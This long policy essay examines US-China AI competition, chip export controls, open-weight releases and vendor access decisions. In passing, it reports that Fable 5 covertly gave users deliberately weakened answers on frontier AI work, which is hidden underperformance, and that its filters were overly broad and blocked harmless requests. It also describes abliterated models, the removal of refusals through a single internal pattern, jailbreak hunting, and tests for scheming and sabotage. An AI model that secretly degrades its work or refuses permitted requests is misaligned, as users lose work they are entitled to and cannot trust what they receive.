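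A long standoff might even produce more dangerous AI, because each side would want systems that could overpower an enemy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and deterrence might delay superintelligence long enough for states to reach an agreement. They can't tell whether deterrence or a race would be more likely to escalate.

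### What rivalry has done to safety rules

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the US government. Trump cancelled the order when he took office in January 2025, and within days told officials to change policies that might hold back AI. The Action Plan that July promised to remove more "red tape".

Arbel and Tokson treat the idea of a race with China as central to this change, but it probably wasn't the only cause. The plan also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety frameworks, which has more to do with American politics than with China.

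AI companies' allies used the same argument against state laws. A trade group described a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation as important in the race against China. But the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1 in July 2025, and California and New York later passed safety laws for frontier developers. State governments have to deal with harm to their own residents, whichever country leads in AI.

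When AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump refused, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and asking American companies not to slow down (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). The White House Accord, signed at the end of that month, covers audits but not speed. In November, Trump told leaders at a summit of Pacific countries that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, but that he would oppose any "globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). In the United States, rivalry has done more to prevent limits on speed than to prevent safety rules altogether.

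The European Union has also loosened its timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date would be August 2028. The Commission wanted European companies to be more competitive, but it also proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models, had taken effect in August 2025, and the Commission didn't propose postponing them.

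China regulated chatbots early and for its own reasons. Since August 2023, it has required security assessments of public AI services that could influence opinion, and since September 2025 it has required companies to label AI-generated content. These rules help the Communist Party control what people read, so China had reason to adopt them whatever the United States did. They do much less to prevent a loss of control over AI systems.

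That danger is now part of the Chinese debate. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao opposed general limits on AI development but supported restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that AI had already begun to contribute to its own improvement. According to DonanımHaber, the Chinese experts rejected a slowdown but were open to working with the United States on safety. Both they and the Trump administration oppose slowing down their own country's AI development, but they accept some safety measures that wouldn't slow it much.

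### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first talks had taken place by September, while Trump was publicly rejecting new safeguards.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both. (The American statement refers to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI.) US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to share their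 methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That would go further than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's state news agency described Xi's remarks more generally, as a call to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

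In its summary of the meeting between Xi and Trump, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The United States had tightened its restrictions on chips days earlier. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, and each side would struggle to check whether the other was keeping them. From outside, an officer who considers a target carefully looks the same as one who approves whatever the computer suggests. Each government decides what to report through the incident channel. The other would probably notice an attack on its own networks, but not a model that escaped inside a foreign laboratory. Even an honest warning could come late, since OpenAI needed a week to understand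 what its own model had done to Hugging Face.

American researchers can check China's testing of AI models more easily than Chinese researchers can check American testing. China's open-weight models can be downloaded and examined, but closed American models can't. Neither side can examine models that the other hasn't released.

A limit on the largest training runs would be easier to verify than any of the current promises, because frontier models still need huge data centers that are hard to hide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that more efficient training could gradually remove this advantage. Inspectors might also learn commercial or military secrets. The incident channel can be useful without inspections. If one country's AI agents accidentally broke into the other's power grid, a prompt explanation might persuade the victim not to retaliate, so either government would have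 a reason to give one.

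## How does competition decide who can use powerful models?

Governments can restrict chips and negotiate with each other, but companies make most of the everyday decisions about who may use a powerful model, at what price and on what conditions. Competition has led them to cut prices sharply, and companies that are behind often give away their models' weights. The leaders keep their best weights secret, choose who can use the most dangerous capabilities and sometimes cut off competitors' access. They often justify these restrictions on safety grounds, sometimes rightly, but the restrictions can also protect their profits.

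### What a cheaper model costs

Developers charge for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) priced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. By November, prices for its successor, a stronger model, started 68% lower, at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

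Other models are cheaper still. Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, on December 1, and Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* gives its price on Amazon's cloud service. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI's prices on the same day. The last column shows the cost of an invented job in which a model reads 200,000 tokens and writes 50,000:

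| | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo (open-weight) | $1 | $3 | $0.35 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (closed) | $2 | $10 | $0.90 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (closed, vetted users only) | $8 | $40 | $3.60 |

The buyer of the cheaper model gets weaker results. *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Ergo scored 65.4 on Amazon's own software engineering test, behind two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* (PYMNTS) puts Ergo's price at a tenth of theirs. Amazon reports that Ergo costs an average of $1.41 per task on its coding tests, so suppose that a closed model costs $14.10 and, to invent some success rates, that it completes 80 tasks out of 100 while Ergo completes 65. Over 100 tasks, the closed model would cost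 about $1,270 more and complete 15 more tasks. It would be the better buy if each failure cost more than about $85 to find and fix, and a couple of hours of a programmer's time can easily cost that much.

Customers who rent Ergo from Amazon are protected against intellectual-property claims over what the model produces, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). A company can also download Ergo and run it on its own machines, but Amazon hasn't said what hardware that takes.

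Buyers of closed models also give up control over how long a model stays available, because the supplier decides. On December 11, after six months' notice, OpenAI will shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 for developers, along with the versions that customers have adapted to their own work. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much per token read, although TecAdmin suggests a cheaper model may be good enough. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it for as long as they like.

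### Why companies that are behind publish their weights

Suppose a leading model costs $2 per million tokens to run and sells for $8. If the developer published the weights, any cloud company could offer the same model, and competition would push the price toward $2. The developer would lose most of its profit on every sale. A company with few customers has much less to lose. By publishing its weights, it may win users, attract programmers who build tools around its model, and force the leader to charge less.

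Amazon first tried a low price for its closed model, Nova 2.0 Pro. In December 2025, one set of tests cost $662 to run on Nova, $817 on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and $1,201 on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price* (2025). But Nova still trailed the best models. A year later, Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo. Amazon can earn money from a free model because it rents out computers, and it launched Ergo together with a new chip that runs the model faster.

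Ergo's licence, however, restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, which makes it harder for a large cloud company to undercut Amazon with Amazon's own model. This gives Amazon some of the protection that leading companies get by keeping their weights secret.

Chinese developers have further reasons to publish their models. DeepSeek and Moonshot are short of chips, and foreign customers can run published models on their own chips without sending data to China. Mistral, a French company that competes with much larger American ones, released ten models in December 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them (*AI Roundup 147*, 2025). A European company can run these models without depending on an American supplier.

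Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company focuses on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on test scores. It offers a service called Tinker for adapting models, and a good free model gives people a reason to use Tinker. In the last phase of Inkling's training, Thinking Machines used data from other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so one company's release helped another compete.

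Leading companies sometimes publish models weaker than their best, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss series. A company that now publishes its best model would have more to lose by publishing the next one if it caught up with the leaders.

### What users escape

People who run an open-weight model themselves avoid the supplier's prices, monitoring and refusals. By default, Anthropic keeps everything customers send to and receive from its Mythos models for 30 days so it can look for misuse. Fable 5, the version it released to the public in June 2026, passed requests about hacking and most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but admitted that the filters would also catch harmless requests.

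Users of a closed model can also lose access to it suddenly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how a US government order on June 12 barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone until July 1. Clark thinks the treatment of open-weight models will determine how much individual liberty people have to use AI, although his own company keeps its best models closed.

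But some of the people who escape a supplier's refusals are criminals. Anyone can download "abliterated" models, which have been altered to remove their tendency to refuse. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Tom's Hardware that removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable, and that the answers it would previously have refused to give may never have been checked for accuracy. She doubts that the benefits to security researchers outweigh the harm.

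But open weights have helped researchers understand safeguards. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, cites studies in which researchers switched off refusals by changing a single pattern in a model's internal activity, and found that refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. Developers of closed models need to know this too. A developer could let vetted researchers do such work without publishing the weights, but it would then choose who looks for its mistakes.

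### Testing a model that nobody can recall

Since users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, its developer has to ask what the model could do without them. Before publishing Inkling and a smaller version, Thinking Machines tested both in three ways:

- Its own staff tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could put it into practice. They also tested responses to harmful text, images and audio, in 17 languages. The results were in line with those of other open-weight models.
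- Four outside organisations tested for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons and hacking, and signs of scheming or sabotage. They found no ability that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models, and no safeguards that were meaningfully weaker.
- The company trained special versions to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These versions gave no new help beyond what comparable open-weight models already offered.

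The last test is the most informative because it comes closest to what a criminal would do with the model. But its result depends on how hard the company tried, and people who download Inkling can keep trying for years with better methods.

The company asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and it is more convincing here than in a safety framework, because nobody can withdraw the models that set the baseline. But every careless release raises the baseline, so a more dangerous model would pass the same test later.

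Outsiders have little evidence to check the conclusion against. Thinking Machines describes its safety results in words, without scores. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) wrote at the model's release that its documentation was much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers and contained almost nothing of interest about the training data.

For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages. It would start with a small group that uses the model over the internet, then open monitored access to everyone, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. Customers could also adapt the model on the company's computers. This allows more misuse than ordinary access, but the company can watch for it and cut people off. The company's Tinker service works this way, so choosing this safer alternative to publishing the weights is also good for its business.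 Thinking Machines hasn't yet set out what evidence would justify each step.

It is also studying whether developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing certain documents from the training data. Early results in biology and chemistry are promising, since much of that knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings. A capable enough model might still work out the missing knowledge.

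### Who got Mythos

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic wanted companies to fix such flaws before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI soon offered its own hacking models on different terms:

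| 2026 | Decision | Who could get access |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software |
| April 14 | OpenAI widens its program for security work | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, after verification |
| May 7 | OpenAI previews GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
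| June 2 | Anthropic adds partners | About 150 more organisations, if they meet security requirements |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone gets Fable 5, with safeguards; existing partners get Mythos 5, with fewer |
| October 6 | Anthropic creates three levels of access | Security professionals who apply and qualify |
| November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists |

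The head start was useful, because by early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use, and its partners included Google and Amazon, which compete with it in AI. Since Anthropic helped these rivals secure their software, it was probably not trying mainly to weaken them.

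Still, a small software company outside the group couldn't use Mythos to check its own products. OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and relied more on verifying users than on picking them. This approach lets in more defenders, but it also gives an attacker with a convincing false identity more chances to get access.

Holding Mythos back prevented fewer attacks as rivals caught up. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that by May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws.

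Anthropic gave a different reason for releasing Fable 5 in June. It had said from the start that a wider release would depend on better safeguards, and it now considered them ready. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one, however, and Anthropic wrote that it had made the filters overly broad to release the model sooner. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the launch came just over a week after the company filed confidentially to go public. That timing is consistent with commercial pressure but doesn't prove that it influenced the release.

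A limited release has commercial advantages too. AIChief points out that it makes distillation harder and gives a company something special to sell to large businesses.

### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Fable 5 had another restriction, which Anthropic disclosed in a paragraph of a 319-page document. If a user asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, Fable would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

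Researchers were furious, including some who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible to users, but didn't remove it.

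AI companies also use contracts to hold back competitors. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to train rival models, and OpenAI says xAI's terms are similar. Such rules become harder to follow as the supplier launches more products. Harvey and Legora, for example, build legal software on Claude and now compete with Anthropic's work assistant, Cowork. mkotlikov complains in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that customers can't know in advance what will count as a competing service.

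Suppliers have also cut customers off entirely. In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding company Windsurf less than five days' notice that it would lose access to Claude, because OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase then fell through. Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself that summer and xAI's engineers in January 2026, according to The State of AI (2026).

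OpenAI did something similar after SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular programming tool that offers several companies' models, for $60 billion in August 2026. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that Cursor would lose access to OpenAI's models on November 12 and get no new ones before then. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms because Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that Musk had acknowledged that xAI trained its models on OpenAI's output.

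Anthropic, by contrast, promised to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. On November 12 OpenAI extended Cursor's access, and on December 2 it agreed to keep supplying models to the tool, now called Grok Build, including its new Astra models. The deal places stronger restrictions on how SpaceX may use the models and their output, but Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that the companies have revealed almost nothing about these restrictions.

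### Telling safety from self-interest

A restriction can be judged by whether it depends on the danger or on who the customer is. Mythos Preview could have helped any attacker, and Anthropic gave it to some competitors. But Windsurf's programmers didn't become more dangerous when OpenAI offered to buy the company, so cutting them off served Anthropic's market position. The later case of Cursor supports this reading. Anthropic treated Cursor differently, although a rival AI developer, SpaceX, had bought it. IDC (2026), a market research firm, considers it plausible that this was because Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power.

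OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX is harder to judge. OpenAI had evidence of a broken promise, and Astra's hacking ability gave it good reason to care who used the model. But the violation that Musk admitted mainly threatened OpenAI's business. OpenAI's change of mind is consistent with a concern for safety if the new protections let it detect misuse, but commercial motives are a more likely explanation if they are weak. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing the protections.

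It also matters whether a company accepts the limits it imposes on others. Anthropic did not do so with the Fable restriction in June, because its own researchers could still use the model to build its successors. Anthropic has since announced that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for such research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It has also postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These steps slow Anthropic without restricting any competitor, so they are better evidence of a concern for safety than a rule that applies only to customers.

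Many restrictions will have both safety and commercial motives. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that American companies' calls for a slower pace reflect real safety concerns as well as "commercial anxiety" about cheap Chinese models. A restriction can prevent attacks even if the company profits from it, but a company that profits has less reason to lift it when the danger has passed. Someone without a stake in the sales could decide when to lift it instead. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like the one it built around Mythos, but Anthropic still decides who gets the model.

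## How do governments use access to AI against rivals and suppliers?

Governments sometimes decide who can use a company's models. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the US government ordered it to. Governments also use access to AI to put pressure on rivals and suppliers. The United States restricts China's supply of advanced chips to slow Chinese AI development. The Pentagon shut Anthropic out of military work because the company wouldn't drop two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude.

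This kind of pressure works best on those who can't find a substitute. China can't yet make enough chips to replace American ones, but its companies build their own strong models and can learn from American models over the internet. The Pentagon needed an AI supplier, but it could use one other than Anthropic.

### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which technology exports need a licence. It restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later.

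BIS scores chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The strictest control starts at 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). The lower threshold stops buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one.

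The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some chips, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation older than its Blackwell chips. Exporters must show that American customers won't go short, and they can send China at most half as many units of a product as they sell for use in the United States. The government also put a 25% tariff on advanced chips imported into the country but not meant for the American market, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Despite the looser licensing policy, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China by November, according to Eastland's *US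 Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Chinese companies had another option, which was to rent chips in someone else's country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers remotely. A new BIS rule, in force since November 19, 2026, is meant to end this:

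| Destination of the chips | Rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China, for chips above the H200's level | Licence needed, and BIS presumes it will refuse |
| China, for chips up to about the H200's level | Licence needed, decided case by case |
| A data center anywhere that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP | Licence needed, decided case by case |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements |
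| United Arab Emirates | Licence needed, unless every party to the deal has advance approval |

The rule's limit of 12 million TPP is the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is enough for a start-up's experiments but far too little to train a frontier model. Connected sites count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting its chips between them. The rule also covers chips that are already abroad, so a data center needs permission to start renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

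Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule removed a never-enforced Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced models. The new system therefore focuses on chips.

Congress may tighten US export controls further. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, and the Match Act would restrict China's access to chipmaking machines.

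### Do the controls slow China down?

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. Epoch AI worked out Horinger's size from satellite images of its cooling equipment and from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, so the figures are approximate, but a modest error would still leave Horinger far smaller than Colossus 2.

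China has plenty of electricity for AI but too few good chips, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as China's, so a Chinese data center would do 40% as much computing as an American one with the same power supply.

Huawei can't easily make up the difference. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei produces in 2026 to have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

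Using Huawei chips delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models, and at the time DeepSeek still ran most of its service on Western hardware, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. By 2026 DeepSeek was willing to use Huawei's newer chips on a large scale, but Huawei could supply less than a tenth of what DeepSeek needed.

China's chipmakers were already behind before 2022, so none of this shows how much computing power China would have without the controls. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce by itself until at least 2028. If that is right, the controls keep a great deal of computing power out of China.

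Critics reply that the controls help Huawei in the long run. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that keeping his company out of China gives Huawei a protected market in which to grow and improve its chips. Huang would profit from looser rules, but there is evidence for his view. Huawei has learned to make up for weaker chips by linking thousands of them into large systems, and the Chinese government is spending heavily on an industry that doesn't depend on American technology.

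The Chinese government also protects its chipmakers from American competition. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators have told new state-funded data centers to use only domestic chips. Looser American rules wouldn't reopen that part of the market. Elsewhere in China, they would probably let American chips take sales from Huawei, because developers there find Chinese chips harder to program and prefer Western ones when they can get them, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

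The controls can therefore slow China now but also make Huawei stronger later. For the next few years, the chip shortage seems to matter more, because Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even if it grew very fast.

Enforcement is another weakness. On December 1, Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China despite the rules. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter limits on remote access, estimates that Chinese companies have access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026. About one million of these are rented in foreign data centers, a number the institute expected to grow to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The actual growth will depend largely on how well the new rule works.

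### Copying the results instead of the computers

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has an advantage of about 16 to 1 in computing power for training, but that American models are only about six and a half months ahead in what they can do. Distillation may partly explain why that lead isn't larger.

A developer sends a strong "teacher" model thousands of questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own "student" model on them. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this to improve Alibaba's Qwen. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages.

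Discovering how to solve hard problems takes a lot of computing power, so export controls make it expensive. Distillation lets a developer skip some of that discovery. The Chinese company pays only for the teacher model's answers, not for the computers the American company used to train it. But the Chinese company still needs chips to train the student model and serve it to users, and the student doesn't acquire all of the teacher's abilities. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

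American companies try to keep such customers out, with limited success. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic traced to Chinese developers averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, few enough that an account could easily pass for an ordinary business customer's.

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says the companies used middlemen called "transfer stations" to hide where requests came from, and shared premium subscriptions between teams of developers. The agencies call this distillation the core of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. Treasury Secretary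 Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of a double standard because American developers distil Chinese models too (National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026)).

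The ministry is right that distillation is common. Thinking Machines, for example, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to train competitors. Distillation itself isn't illegal, so the American complaint depends on the fake accounts, the breached terms of use, and whether a court would treat the output as stolen property. In talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

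People also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power would normally mean a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead roughly in half. But clever engineering would also shorten the lead, and outsiders can't easily separate the two effects.

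### American companies on Chinese models

While the US government tries to keep American technology out of China, American companies are adopting Chinese models. In August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, and most of those were Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes this figure from a November report by Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees. The figure leaves out companies that run the models on their own machines, but OpenRouter users are probably more willing than most to switch models.

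The chairs' staff spent seven months looking at three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi. All three said they chose models for their performance, price, speed and flexibility. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

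US lawmakers Garbarino and Moolenaar want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, and to remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure such as power grids. They would also stop companies from spending federal cybersecurity grants on these models, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Other private companies could keep using them. The report also recommends supporting American open-weight models, which Uren considers its best idea.

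Uren finds the report vague about the security risks. The report warns that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, but he points out that this is true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

The chairs also fear that Beijing wants other countries to depend on its models. Open weights are poorly suited to sudden pressure, because China can't switch off a copy that an American company runs itself. It could stop its developers from publishing new models, but users would fall behind gradually and have time to find another supplier. China could much more easily cut off a company that rents a Chinese model from a Chinese cloud service.

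### What other countries can get

Most countries can't build frontier models and have to get chips and models from elsewhere. They depend mainly on American designers for the best chips, and the United States sets the conditions for getting them.

An American cloud company that meets the reporting requirements can import advanced chips into Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company needs one. Malaysian customers may therefore find it easier to rent computing power from an American supplier than to own it. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from November 19 to get a licence, or they risk losing future supplies. The Commerce Department has also warned that it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centers there would have to disclose how many AI chips they import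 and how much power they use.

The United Arab Emirates faces stricter terms. It can import the chips without a licence only if every company involved has advance approval, so the US government can decide which Emirati companies can grow.

Anyone in either country can download open models such as Kimi or Qwen for free, but a large model needs many specialised chips to run on, and these usually come from an American company. Huawei is an alternative in principle, but it can't even supply DeepSeek. A country can use American closed models without owning chips, but Washington can cut off foreign users, as it did with Fable 5.

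A country that wants to be independent of both the United States and China would gain more from a secure supply of chips than from its own AI model. Chinese open-weight models give it some bargaining power with American model companies, but almost none with Nvidia or the US government.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The United States has used access against one of its own companies too. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had already built a version of Claude for national security work, but it still barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for such weapons and that AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy.

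Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to accept "all lawful uses". When the Pentagon and Anthropic couldn't agree, he announced in February 2026 that the company was a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon made the designation official in early March. Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive this label, which is more often given to companies linked to foreign adversaries. Defence contractors now have to certify that they don't use Claude in their military work, though they can use it elsewhere, according to Thubron in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

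Anthropic's rivals accepted broader terms. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI both agreed to all lawful uses. OpenAI's contract refers to existing law and policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons. After a public backlash, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, which came close to one of the limits Anthropic had wanted.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws:

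| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk under the law? | An adversary that may sabotage or subvert government systems | Anyone who could deny, disrupt or manipulate how the technology works |
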